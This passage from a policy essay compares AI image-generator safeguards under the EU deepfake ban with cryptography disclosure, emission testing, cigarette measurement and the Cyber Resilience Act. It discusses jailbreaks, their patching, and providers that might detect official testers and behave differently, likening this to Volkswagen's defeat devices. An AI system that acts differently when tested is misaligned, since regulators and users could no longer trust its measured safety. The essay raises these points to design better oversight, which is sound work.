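On 16 November 2026 Anthropic gave several cryptographers a set of results on lattices that one of its AI models had found. It published them on 30 November. The same day, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) assessed them in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). CIRG is a newly formed panel of 21 experts, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026).

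The main result is a quantum method for attacking structured lattices, the type that ML-KEM and ML-DSA use. Such a lattice consists of several components of size n. With the number of components fixed, the work grows roughly as

n^(c log n)

for some constant c. This is much slower than exponential growth. If the work were exactly 2ⁿ, doubling n from 1,024 to 2,048 would square it. If it were n^(log₂ n), the same doubling would raise it only from 2¹⁰⁰ to 2¹²¹.

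But the formula describes what happens as n becomes very large, whereas ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and become stronger by adding components. At these sizes the new method is far slower than older attacks, which are already far from practical. CIRG estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the weakest versions. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also concludes that the attack does not break lattice-based cryptography. CIRG still expects someone to improve the attack soon, so it recommends systems that let engineers replace a cryptographic method quickly, and more standards based on other kinds of mathematics.

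A more urgent warning came on 2 December, when the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Cyber Director's office announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography already in use (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum methods.

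NIST (2026) responded on 3 December that it had assessed the results Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their transition. According to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), NIST also plans to retire older methods earlier than scheduled. The timetable it had spent two years finalising was therefore out of date after 37 days.

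On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They described the weaknesses as flaws in the underlying mathematics that "have always existed" and are unrelated to the lattice results. The companies had reported the flaws to the US government and would not publish their methods. Both now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

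Neither the companies nor the government named the affected methods. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, compared the NSA's new advice with its earlier recommendations and inferred that common 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. That is an informed guess by an experienced cryptographic engineer, but website operators should not have to guess which methods to replace.

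#### Why the response was fast

Outside experts assessed the lattice results in two weeks, and NIST endorsed its standards three days after the results became public. Both could give clear advice largely because replacements for RSA and elliptic curves already existed. NIST had started looking for them a decade earlier, when the danger seemed remote. If the companies had found the same weaknesses in 2016, the government could have warned just as urgently, but it would have had no finished standard to recommend.

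Replacing the old methods will take much longer. NIST estimates that adoption across all the technology in use could take 10 to 20 years, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026). The same article cites an official audit from October that found none of 24 large federal agencies had fully carried out the three preparatory practices it examined. Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026) adds that no standard for agreeing on keys without lattices is finished, so if someone made Anthropic's lattice attack practical next year, NIST would have much less to offer.

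### Where the comparison with AI safeguards fails

Cryptographers can define failure precisely. A cipher fails if an attacker can learn something about the message with less work than its designers promised it would take, and anyone can check a proposed key by trying it. No one can check for a violation of the EU ban from a picture alone, because the picture does not show whether the person in it consented.

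The definition also lets cryptographers call a method broken long before anyone can exploit it. SHA-1 was broken in this sense 12 years before researchers found the first collision, so NIST had time to ban its use in new signatures. Researchers rarely get such warning of a jailbreak, because they usually discover one by making it work.

AI safeguards also lack a comparable margin. FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak would cost at least 240 times as much for the two strongest models as for the weakest. Adding eight bits to a cipher's key multiplies the work of trying every key by 256, and the designer can calculate this in advance. No provider knows how to make its filter a billion times harder to defeat, or how to prove that it has.

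One reason is that a cipher relies on a secret key, which legitimate users have and attackers do not, so its designers can publish everything else. An image editor gives everyone the same text box, and its filter has to detect misuse from the request, so the provider has more reason to keep the filter's design secret.

The exception is that some AI safeguards are easier to replace than ciphers. A cipher may be built into millions of devices whose owners have never heard of it, and two computers can communicate only if they support the same one. The provider of a hosted image editor, however, can install a new filter for every user in an afternoon. Providers cannot do this for open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

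The slow replacement of DES and SHA-1 does little to excuse a provider that takes months to block a known jailbreak. Most of the delay in cryptography came from having to coordinate thousands of organisations, whereas a company that runs its own service does not have to wait for anyone else.

### Practices worth copying

Of NIST's methods, public attack programmes carry over best to AI. Jailbreak bounties and competitions like Gray Swan's already resemble NIST's competitions, but they usually test a company's own product, often one already on sale. The algorithms entered in NIST's competitions faced rivals' best attacks before anyone relied on them. An authority could similarly invite providers' safety teams to attack one another's image editors before a major release, as long as the law protected the testers.

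CIRG asks AI companies to report which cryptographic systems they attacked without success and how much effort they spent on each. Providers could publish the same information about their safeguards without revealing any jailbreaks.

Retirement dates would need to come much sooner for AI. For example, an authority could accept a test of a filter for six months, then require the provider to repeat it with current attacks. It could also announce that a type of safeguard, such as a keyword list used on its own, will no longer count as adequate after a certain date. Providers would then know in advance when the duty would become stricter, which they cannot learn from the words "state of the art". However, the date must not guarantee that a safeguard will count as adequate until then. If someone defeats a filter in its second month, it is inadequate from then on, just as NIST cannot keep its October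 timetable unchanged after the discoveries of December.

Confidential disclosure gives defenders time to act before attackers learn the details. But Soghoian argues that secrecy about the December findings has left the public relying on rumours, and that a panicked migration will cost more and could take down important systems. Soghoian also cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA had already shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography and wanted a "first look" at future findings. If this continues, it will weaken the open testing that made the standards trustworthy, because outsiders cannot test claims they are not allowed to see.

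Jailbreaks of a hosted service need much less secrecy, because the provider can fix its own system within days or weeks. A researcher could report one privately and publish it after a fixed period, perhaps 30 days. That would protect potential victims while the provider worked on a fix, and would stop the provider from hiding the failure indefinitely. Deciding when to publish is harder for open-weight models, because old copies stay vulnerable however long the researcher waits.

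## Emission limits: best available techniques and gamed tests

Nobody can calculate how clean a power station ought to be in the way cryptographers can calculate how much work an attack on a cipher should take. EU regulators instead measure what existing plants achieve and base binding limits on the results. In 1970, American legislators set limits for cars that no manufacturer could yet meet. Either approach works only if the measurements reflect normal use, and makers of diesel cars and cigarettes have sold products that did far better in the laboratory than in everyday use.

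### How factory measurements become law

Power stations, steelworks and other large installations in the EU need a permit with emission limits based on "best available techniques". Under *Directive (EU) 2024/1785* (2024), which amended the older law on industrial emissions, a technique is available if companies in the sector can use it under economically and technically viable conditions. The best techniques are those that most effectively protect the environment as a whole. This standard is close to the "state of the art" in the Kalkar decision, but officials convert "best available techniques" into numbers.

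They do so through an exchange of information run by a European Commission office in Seville, with experts from governments, industry and environmental groups. *Best Available Techniques (BAT) Reference Document for Large Combustion Plants* (Lecomte, Ferrería de la Fuente and colleagues, 2017) describes how this worked for power stations and similar plants. The review began in March 2011, and in 2012 operators filled in questionnaires about their plants' emissions. National authorities and the Seville office checked the answers. Some operators had subtracted the measurement uncertainty from their figures, which made their plants look cleaner, so the office added it back.

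The experts then looked for the best results in the data, examined how plants had achieved them and at what cost, and chose techniques and emission levels. These choices form the "BAT conclusions", one chapter of the reference document. The Commission adopted that chapter as a legal decision in July 2017. Such conclusions become binding on existing plants within four years, according to the European Environment Agency's *Best available techniques to cut the use and impact of hazardous chemicals*. The process took more than ten years, and by the deadline the questionnaires were nine years old.

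The conclusions usually give a range. For nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/2326* (2021) gives yearly averages of 65 to 85 milligrams per cubic metre of exhaust gas for the largest new plants that burn powdered coal, and 65 to 150 for existing plants of that kind. The decision lists suitable techniques, from better burners to catalysts, but an operator may use any other technique that protects the environment equally well. The operator must measure the plant's nitrogen oxide emissions continuously.

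National authorities often set permits at the lax end of the range, even where a plant could do better. The 2024 directive requires them to set the strictest limit the plant can achieve, and requires the operator to assess whether the plant can reach the strict end. If an existing coal plant could get down to 90 milligrams, an authority could previously allow it 150 but should now require 90. Some existing installations may have until 2036 before this rule applies to them.

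The exchange is also open to lobbying. Lecomte and colleagues list twelve industry associations among the main contributors and one environmental organisation, the European Environmental Bureau (EEB). The EEB (2017) later complained that pressure from Greece, Spain and the United Kingdom had significantly weakened the limits for large diesel engines on islands. Poland objected that the limits were too strict and sued. In January 2021 the EU's General Court annulled the conclusions because the Commission had used the wrong voting rules, but it kept them in force until the Commission adopted the same limits again that November.

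The 2024 directive aims to have each reference document reviewed every eight years and allows at most four years for each exchange. The European Commission is far from meeting that schedule. In its list, *BAT reference documents*, 25 of the 34 finished documents date from before December 2018, and the one on industrial cooling systems is from 2001. In July 2026 a committee of national representatives approved revised rules for the exchange, according to the Commission's *BREF News* (2026).

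### Forcing technology that does not exist yet

Limits drawn from the best existing plants never require more than somebody has already achieved. Technology-forcing laws instead set a result beyond current practice and a deadline for industry to reach it. The Clean Air Act of 1970 is probably the most famous American example, according to Equitable Growth (2016). It required new cars to emit 90 per cent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (mostly unburnt fuel) by the 1975 model year, and 90 per cent less nitrogen oxides by 1976. Lawmakers knew that the necessary technology did not exist (MECA, *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*).

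They also had reason to distrust what carmakers said was possible. The engineer Eugène Houdry had built a rudimentary catalytic converter by the late 1950s. According to Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s*, manufacturers then took part in what the government called a conspiracy to keep emission controls off the market. The case ended in an antitrust settlement. A state-of-the-art clause is weak when a whole industry delays together, but a fixed date applies even if no company has moved ahead.

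The Act let the administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) postpone the 1975 limits by one year if, among other conditions, the manufacturer had made every good-faith effort to meet them and showed that effective technology was not available in time. Volvo and four American companies applied in 1972, and the administrator, William Ruckelshaus, refused. The American companies went to court, and in February 1973, in *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus*, a federal appeals court told him to reconsider. The court thought that wrongly refusing a delay was riskier than wrongly granting one, since a refusal could stop car production and put people out of work. To rely on a prediction that the technology would be ready, the EPA had to show that its prediction method was reliable.

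Ruckelshaus granted the delay in April 1973 but added interim limits, in a decision reprinted in the U.S. Senate's *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973). Most cars could meet the national limits without a catalytic converter. The limits for California, which bought about a tenth of new cars, were strict enough to require converters, so manufacturers would learn to mass-produce converters before they had to fit them nationwide. Chrysler had argued that many converters would fail in customers' hands, while Ford and General Motors had offered to start in California. Honda and the maker of Mazda cars planned to sell different engines that needed no converter.

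Catalytic converters arrived in 1975, but Congress postponed the full limits in 1974 and again in 1977. The EPA timeline *Milestones* records that new cars first met the amended standards in 1981.

| Pollutant | Car without controls (grams per mile) | Limit set as a goal in 1970 (grams per mile) | Original model year | Model year it took effect | Delay |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hydrocarbons | 8.7 | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 | 5 years |
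| Carbon monoxide | 87 | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981 | 6 years |
| Nitrogen oxides | 3.5 | 0.4 | 1976 | 1994 | 18 years |

Every deadline in the law was missed, but the law still worked. Cars are now 99 per cent cleaner than in 1970, according to Resilience's *How California's war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules* (2026). Despite fears of economic damage, a study for the California Air Resources Board found that the rules had only a minor effect on total sales of new cars. Because lead ruins the catalysts in catalytic converters, oil companies also had to sell unleaded petrol, and lead levels in the air fell dramatically.

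A legislator could try the same with image generators, such as by setting a maximum failure rate for 2029 that no current filter achieves. The argument for postponement would be weaker than in 1973, because the provider of an image editor can stop accepting photographs of people and keep the rest of its service running, while a carmaker without an approved engine has nothing to sell. But carmakers had a fixed target. A converter that met the limit in 1981 would meet the same limit in 1982 if it stayed in good condition, whereas nobody can promise that a filter will still meet its limit a year later.

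### Defeat devices and road tests

Regulators used to test cars only in laboratories, on rollers, with a fixed pattern of speeds. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected these tests from clues such as the steering wheel's position and how long the engine had been running. It ran the emission controls fully during a test but turned them down on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Engineers at West Virginia University noticed the difference when they measured the cars' emissions on the road with portable equipment. In September 2015 the EPA accused the company of cheating, and Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

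EU law already banned "defeat devices", parts or software that make emission controls less effective in normal use, unless they were needed to protect the engine from damage and keep the car safe. Manufacturers relied on this exception for software that reduced exhaust cleaning in cold or hot weather. In July 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union considered Volkswagen software that cleaned the exhaust fully only between 15 and 33 degrees Celsius. It held that the exception could not cover a device that would have to operate for most of the year under normal driving conditions. Laboratories were always warm enough for full cleaning, so the software could pass without detecting a test. An image filter that worked well only on plain requests in English could likewise pass an official test that contained only such requests.

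Since September 2017 new car models in the EU have also had to pass a test on public roads. The legal limit for nitrogen oxides from diesel cars was 80 milligrams per kilometre, but the Commission let them emit 2.1 times as much on the road, or 168 milligrams. From 2020 the factor for new models was to fall to 1.5, or 120 milligrams. The Commission argued that portable equipment was less accurate and that manufacturers needed time to adapt.

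Paris, Brussels and Madrid, which wanted to restrict polluting cars, challenged the factors. In December 2018 the General Court agreed that the Commission had in effect raised a limit it had no power to change. In January 2022 the Court of Justice overturned that judgment because the cities were not entitled to sue, so it never decided whether the factors were lawful. The Commission meanwhile lowered the factors, and for models approved since September 2023 the factor is 1.1, or 88 milligrams.

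The dispute arose because part of a single tolerance figure allowed for errors in the equipment and the rest permitted more pollution. The 2024 directive on industrial emissions keeps the two apart by limiting any correction to a plant's readings to the uncertainty of the measuring method.

A test of AI safeguards needs the same care, because a measured failure rate always has some random error. An authority may interpret that uncertainty in the provider's favor, but it should say so. If it also wants to give providers time to improve, it should openly set a higher limit with an end date.

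### Cigarettes with holes in the filter

EU law limits the smoke from one cigarette to 10 milligrams of tar, 1 milligram of nicotine and 10 milligrams of carbon monoxide. Laboratories measure these amounts with a machine that takes a 35-millilitre puff once a minute, following methods published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Many filters have tiny holes that let in air and dilute the smoke. The machine leaves the holes open, but a smoker's lips and fingers partly cover them. Smokers also puff harder when the smoke is weak.

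In 2018 the Dutch public health institute RIVM measured 100 kinds of cigarette with a method that closes the holes in the filter and takes larger, more frequent puffs. It found 2 to 26 times as much tar as the ISO method had, depending on the brand. This method does not reproduce every smoker's habits either, but it shows how much the official figure depends on the holes being open. Unlike Volkswagen, the manufacturers passed the test the law prescribed without having to hide anything.

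The Dutch youth organisation Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd and others asked the authorities to take such cigarettes off the market. The case reached the Court of Justice, which held in *Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd* (2022) that the directive prescribed the ISO methods and was valid. The Court also rejected the argument that the rule was invalid because the tobacco industry had helped write the standards.

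But the EU had never published the text of those standards in its Official Journal, and people had to buy them. The Court therefore held that the methods could not bind the general public, although they could bind manufacturers, which had access to them through national standards bodies. If the ISO methods did not bind the campaigners, the Dutch court would have to decide whether another method was suitable. A suitable method had to measure what cigarettes release when people use them as intended, reflect scientific developments and protect health, especially that of young people.

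The ruling gives victims of sexual deepfakes a useful argument, though it does not settle their case. If the EU made a test for image generators compulsory but kept its text behind a paywall, a provider could struggle to rely on a good result against someone without free access to the method. The argument is weaker for ordinary harmonised standards, because companies may choose whether to follow them. The cigarette case also shows how hard it is to remove a bad test once legislators have written it into law. EU legislators would do better to require a test that reflects actual use and leave the details to a document that officials can replace quickly.

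### Using these methods for AI safeguards

A well-maintained catalyst that removes 90 per cent of nitrogen oxides this year will remove about 90 per cent next year, because the pollutant does not adapt to it. An emission limit based on old data may therefore be too lax, but it still makes sense. A nine-year-old test of an image filter would be nearly worthless, because attackers keep changing their methods. Pollution regulators have to guard against cheating by the companies they regulate. An AI authority has to deal with providers that might prepare for the test and also with users who attack the safeguards.

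A power station's sensor measures the pollution that gets past the filter. The provider of a hosted image editor has no equally good way to measure the harmful images its filter misses. It can run a classifier over the finished images, but if the classifier could quickly recognise everything the filter missed, the provider would already be using it as a filter. Slower software, human checks of a small sample and victims' reports can find some of the missed images.

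Despite these differences, an authority can still base limits on the best performers. It could send the same new attacks to every large image editor at the same time. If the best three let through between 0.1 and 0.3 per cent of forbidden requests, that range could become the starting point for all providers, and any provider that wanted a laxer limit would have to explain what prevents its system from doing as well. This fits the ban, which requires safeguards to be reasonable for the specific system. As with the coal plants, the authority should not let every provider settle at 0.3 per cent when some could reach 0.1.

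Choosing the best performer on one measure can make results worse on another. Some equipment that removes nitrogen oxides uses ammonia, and a little of it escapes, so the limits for combustion plants also cap ammonia emissions, in most cases at 3 to 10 milligrams per cubic metre. China's cap on wrongful refusals similarly limits a side effect of AI filters.

Industrial pollution law also requires more than the best available techniques if the air or water around a plant would still be dirtier than EU quality standards allow. The permit must then include additional measures, such as a cap on the plant's total emissions or a reduction in its capacity. The deepfake ban sets no such limit on the total number of victims. An authority could still apply the same idea when it decides what is "adequate", and expect a service with millions of users to restrict risky features even if its failure rate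 is as low as any other service's.

Eight years is far too long between reviews for AI, but a fixed cycle is still better than waiting for a scandal to force a revision of the limit. Yearly tests would be realistic for hosted services, whose filters are easy to replace. The Seville documents show that a legal deadline for review is not enough, because the old limit stays in place when the review is late. Legislators could have the old limit automatically replaced by the best performers' latest results.

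Road tests carry over to AI most directly, because an authority can repeat its official tests through ordinary accounts and add jailbreaks that users share. If an image editor fails 0.1 per cent of the official tests and 5 per cent of those sent from ordinary accounts, the provider should have to explain the gap. The law could also forbid providers to detect testers and treat them differently, as it forbids defeat devices in cars. An authority that found software for doing this could then act without first proving how many forbidden pictures it had let through.

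## Security rules for connected products: from fixed features to a duty to patch

Attackers keep looking for new ways to misuse routers, baby monitors and smartwatches, as they do with AI models but not with cars or power stations. This makes the EU's security rules for connected products the closest precedent for a duty to prevent harmful outputs. In 2022 the EU published requirements that such products must meet when they go on sale. A newer law, which applies in full from December 2027, also requires manufacturers to keep patching them after sale.

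### The radio equipment rules

The Radio Equipment Directive of 2014 covers products that communicate by radio waves, including anything with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Three of its requirements concern security: a product must not harm the network, must protect personal data and privacy, and must help protect people from fraud. These requirements apply only to the kinds of product that the European Commission selects, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/30* (2022) lists them. The network rule covers all radio equipment that can communicate over the internet. The privacy rule also covers toys, childcare devices and wearables that never go online, if they process personal data. The fraud rule covers internet-connected equipment that lets people transfer money.

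The requirements were due to apply from 1 August 2024. In August 2022 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for harmonised standards by 30 September 2023, but they wanted at least nine more months, partly because nobody had written harmonised standards on these subjects before. The Commission postponed the requirements by a year in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2444* (2023), arguing that compliance without standards would be "very cumbersome". Legislators later postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for much the same reason.

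The standards were published as EN 18031, in three parts. The European Commission cited them in the Official Journal in January 2025, six months before the new date, but its *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/138* (2025) restricted the presumption of conformity.

| Subject | What EN 18031 contains | What the Commission decided |
|---|---|---|
| "Rationale" and "guidance" sections, all parts | Explanations and examples, but no specifications | These sections give no presumption |
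| Passwords, all parts | An option to let users have no password | No presumption if users can go without one |
| Toys and childcare devices, part 2 | A choice of access controls, some of which may not work with parental control | No presumption unless a parent or guardian can control access |
| Updates for equipment that handles money, part 3 | A choice of digital signatures, secure communication, access control or another method | These criteria give no presumption |

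The Commission objected to the password option because a device without a password is obviously at risk of unauthorised access. It also found that none of the update methods was enough by itself to protect financial assets. A full presumption would have required authorities to treat products with these weaknesses as compliant until they could show otherwise.

Manufacturers can avoid some of the restrictions. The European Commission's *Guidance on the application of the harmonised standards series EN 18031:2024* explains that a company can still rely on the standard and assess its own product if it makes users set a password. But if the clause on updates in part 3 applies to a product, the company has to pay an outside body to assess it, however good the design. Twenty-four bodies were qualified to do this when the Commission issued the guidance.

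Drafting by consensus naturally produces optional weak settings, because experts who disagree can settle the matter by permitting both solutions. A standard on image generators could have the same fault if it let providers choose between filtering requests, filtering finished pictures and some "other" method, since one layer is rarely enough. If legislators ever extended the presumption of conformity to the deepfake ban, the Commission could cite such a standard but withhold the presumption from providers that used only one layer, which would be quicker than sending the whole text back to the committee.

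The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/339* (2026) repeals the radio rules from 11 December 2027, when the Cyber Resilience Act takes over. The Commission plans to remove the references to EN 18031 afterwards. The radio rules will have applied for less than two and a half years, after they took more than three and a half years to get from publication to application.

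### A duty that continues after the sale

The Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", which include software as well as devices. A manufacturer may sell such a product only if it is secure enough and the company has proper procedures for dealing with flaws. An authority can therefore find that a company's procedures break the law even if nobody has yet attacked its product.

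Annex I lists both sets of requirements (cyberresilienceact.eu, *The CRA; Annexes I–VIII*). Subject to the manufacturer's risk assessment, a product must reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities", with secure default settings and a way to receive security updates. The manufacturer must then test it regularly, provide an address for reporting flaws, and fix them "without delay" in relation to the risk. Security updates must normally be free. Once an update is available, the manufacturer must also publish information about the flaw it fixes, but may wait until users have had a chance to install the update.

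The rule about known flaws applies when the manufacturer places the product on the market, according to the summary of the Commission's advice in Sorena's *Known exploitable vulnerabilities at launch*. The continuing duty to handle vulnerabilities covers flaws found later. It lasts for a support period of at least five years, or the product's expected lifetime if that is shorter, and buyers must be able to see the end date when they pay. A company may limit its fixes to the latest version of its software if users of older versions can upgrade free and without buying new equipment.

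Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that has reason to believe during the support period that its product or procedures do not meet the Act's requirements must immediately correct them or, where appropriate, withdraw or recall the product. It cannot defend inaction by arguing that the product was lawful on the day it reached the market, an argument still open under the deepfake ban to a provider that ignores misuse after launch.

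The Act still needs standards to define words like "appropriate" and "effective". noze's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a consultancy's guide from the summer, lists the first for the third quarter of 2026 and others for 30 October 2027. The later date is six weeks before manufacturers have to comply, and the Commission must still assess and cite each standard. Meanwhile, companies have more than 80 pages of Commission guidance, published on 27 July 2026. It is not binding, but Jones Day, in *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), expects authorities to follow it.

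### Reporting within 24 hours

One part of the Act already applies. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. They report through a single website, which was live that month (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). Each report goes to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to a national incident response team. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) gives the deadlines.

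| What the manufacturer sends | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of learning of it | Within 24 hours of learning of it |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of learning of it | Within 72 hours of learning of it |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available | Within one month of the fuller notification |

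The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the problem and how to protect themselves. If the manufacturer is too slow, the national team may tell them instead.

ENISA does not appear to have published figures on the first three months of reports, so outsiders cannot yet judge how well companies are complying.

These deadlines apply to reports, and the Act sets no fixed deadline for the repair. The final report is due only after a remedy exists, so a company that takes three months to produce one is not late with its report. Until December 2027, the Act requires manufacturers to report exploited flaws but not to fix them. After that, a company that takes that long may be in breach of the duty to remedy flaws without delay, but an authority will have to show that three months was too long for that particular flaw.

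### The rule that links the two laws

Some AI systems fall under both the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act. Recruitment software that an employer installs on its own computers is one likely example. To spare companies from proving the same thing twice, the European Union added Article 42(3) to the AI Act in 2026. A high-risk system that meets the conditions in Article 12(1) of the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. There are three conditions:

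- The product meets the security requirements in Annex I.
- The manufacturer's procedures for handling vulnerabilities meet the requirements there too.
- The manufacturer's formal declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 demands.

The last condition prevents the rule from becoming a loophole. Article 15 also covers attacks on the model itself, so a company that had secured its login page and database but never tested the model against hostile inputs could not honestly make that declaration. The rule does not cover Article 15's requirements on accuracy and robustness, so the company has to meet those separately.

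Article 42(3) repeats a rule that has been in the Cyber Resilience Act since 2024. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, legislators repeated it only to make it easier to find. The rule will start to matter in December 2027, when the duties for high-risk AI uses such as recruitment and the rest of the Cyber Resilience Act begin to apply nine days apart.

The link does not extend to the deepfake ban, because meeting Article 15 would not prove compliance with Article 5. Many image generators may also fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products and the remote servers they depend on but generally not website-only services. Its methods are therefore useful mainly as a model for how legislators or the Commission could write the duty on AI providers.

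### A "known exploitable vulnerability" in a model

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a vulnerability is a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and it counts as exploitable if an adversary could use it effectively "under practical operational conditions". A jailbreak that works through the ordinary text box easily meets the test for exploitability. An attack that requires access to the model's internal activity would not, unless the model is open-weight.

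It is less clear whether a jailbreak counts as a *security* weakness. The Act mainly protects data and the functions of a device, and someone who tricks an image editor into undressing a classmate in a photo steals no data and damages no computer. But the Act takes its definition of a cyber threat from an earlier law that also mentions harm to other people. A rule written for AI should remove the doubt by defining the weakness as a way to obtain a forbidden output.

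The word "known" is harder to interpret. Every provider knows that someone can jailbreak its model, so if that general knowledge were enough, no provider could release a model. But a rule that covered only specific prompts would achieve little, because a provider could block the exact wording a tester reported and release the model while many variations still worked.

The sensible reading lies in between, and software law already suggests it. A software company knows that its program almost certainly contains undiscovered bugs, but it breaks the rule only if it releases the program with a bug that somebody has identified. For a model, the equivalent of an identified bug would be a jailbreak method that a tester can describe and another person can repeat, such as hiding a request in a particular kind of code. A provider would have to show that it had dealt with the method and its obvious variations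 before launch. GPT-5.6 would have been a hard case, because OpenAI had acted on the jailbreaks that testers reported before release but the testers expected to find similar ones.

A rule about known flaws also gives a company a reason not to look for them. The Cyber Resilience Act counters this by requiring regular tests and a way for outsiders to report problems. An AI rule would need both, along with legal protection for people who test whether a model can produce child abuse material.

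### Whether a provider can patch a jailbreak

Suppose a program crashes when someone enters a name longer than 100 characters, and an attacker can use the crash to take control. The programmer adds a line that rejects longer names. Anyone can check that the attack no longer works, and customers with shorter names notice no difference. The flaw stays fixed unless somebody removes the line.

Because a model has no faulty line of code to correct, the provider collects examples of the jailbreak and trains a filter, or the model itself, to recognise them. It is uncertain how far the repair extends to variations of the jailbreak. The repair may also affect other users, as when Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 blocked a larger number of harmless programming requests. Later training can also bring an old weakness back.

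The Act allows for some of this, since it refers to "corrective or mitigating measures" and does not demand a perfect repair. According to Sorena's *EU Cyber Resilience Act FAQ Vulnerability Handling*, the Commission advises that not every vulnerability needs a patch, because the response depends on the risk. The provider of an image editor could therefore respond to a new jailbreak by suspending photo uploads for a few days while it trained a better filter. The Act also requires manufacturers to deliver security updates separately from new features where technically feasible. A provider can update a separate filter this way, but retraining the model may change its answers for all users.

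The larger difference is that the owner of a baby monitor wants a flaw fixed, whereas a person using a jailbreak to make sexual deepfakes wants it to keep working. Telling the monitor's owners about the flaw and sending them an update helps them stop strangers from watching the nursery. A notice to all of an AI model's users would advertise the jailbreak, and a deepfake maker running an open-weight model at home would decline the update. The Act's reporting rule would not cover that person's jailbreak either, because it applies to exploitation "without permission of the system owner", and a person who attacks a model on their own computer is the system owner.

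Defenders can deploy fixes more easily for hosted models than for routers. Thousands of customers may never install a router manufacturer's patch, even a perfect one, whereas the provider of a hosted image editor can update its filter without anyone's cooperation.

### How fast providers have closed reported jailbreaks

The few documented cases are mixed. Anthropic had a new classifier for Fable 5 within 18 days of the US export controls. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after the UK AI Security Institute broke them, but the institute could not verify the final version. Both cases concerned cyberattacks and involved the best-resourced companies, with a government watching. They are little evidence of how long a small image-editing company would take to respond to a victim's complaint.

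A reporting duty modelled on the Cyber Resilience Act would produce better evidence, but legislators would have to change what triggers it. Under the Act, the deadlines for reporting a vulnerability start when the manufacturer learns that a malicious actor has exploited it. Amazon's researchers were not malicious, so their discovery alone would not have required a report. For the deepfake ban, the duty could start whenever a researcher, a victim or anyone else gives a provider credible evidence of a repeatable way to obtain forbidden pictures. The provider would report the method confidentially within 24 hours, and later state when it blocked the method and how it tested the fix. After a year, the authority would know how long competent providers normally take, and could use this to decide when a delay in correcting misuse becomes a breach.

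## How a case would be decided after a safeguard fails

A case under the EU ban will often start with a complaint. Someone finds a nude deepfake of herself, learns which image editor a colleague used to make it, and reports the editor's provider. The picture shows that the safeguards failed once. Whether the provider broke the law depends on what the authority can find out about those safeguards, who has to prove that they were adequate, and whether the authority judges them against the technology of one date or another. The ban is days old and has produced no rulings, so the best guides are its text and the case law on data breaches.

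### Who investigates

The European Union rewrote Article 75 of the AI Act in 2026 to divide the work between the AI Office and national authorities. The AI Office handles most systems made by the same company or group as the general-purpose model they run on, and those that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. National market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale, handle the rest. A complaint about Grok would go to the AI Office, and one about a nudifier site that runs on someone else's model would go to a national authority. National authorities also deal with most people and companies accused of misusing a system.

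Some providers will be hard to classify. For example, a company that trained a small model only to retouch portraits could argue that the model is not general-purpose, which would move the case to a national authority.

The European Commission has opened an online complaint tool for the AI Office's cases and says individuals and organisations can also go directly to court. If a national authority has good reason to suspect a provider that only the AI Office may supervise, it can ask the AI Office to step in, and the AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act. The new articles set no deadline for finishing an investigation.

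The national authorities are the weaker part of this arrangement. Member states had to name theirs by August 2025, but in July 2026 EU legislators still cited "the delayed establishment of national competent authorities" as a reason to postpone the high-risk rules. They did not postpone the ban further for that reason. When the Commission announced the start of the ban, it did not say how many countries had named an authority. In a country without one, the victim of a small nudifier site may be able to turn only to the police and the courts.

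### Evidence, orders and fines

The AI Office can start with a simple request for information. A company may ignore the request but may not give a misleading answer. If the Office issues a formal decision instead, the company must reply, and an incomplete answer can also lead to a fine. Officials can enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with a judge's permission where national law requires it.

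The AI Office can also order a provider to give access to its system, explain how it works and preserve data. An order to preserve data could decide a case, because the logs of prompts and pictures may be the only record of how often a jailbreak worked. A company that deletes its logs after 30 days could lose that record before anyone asks for it.

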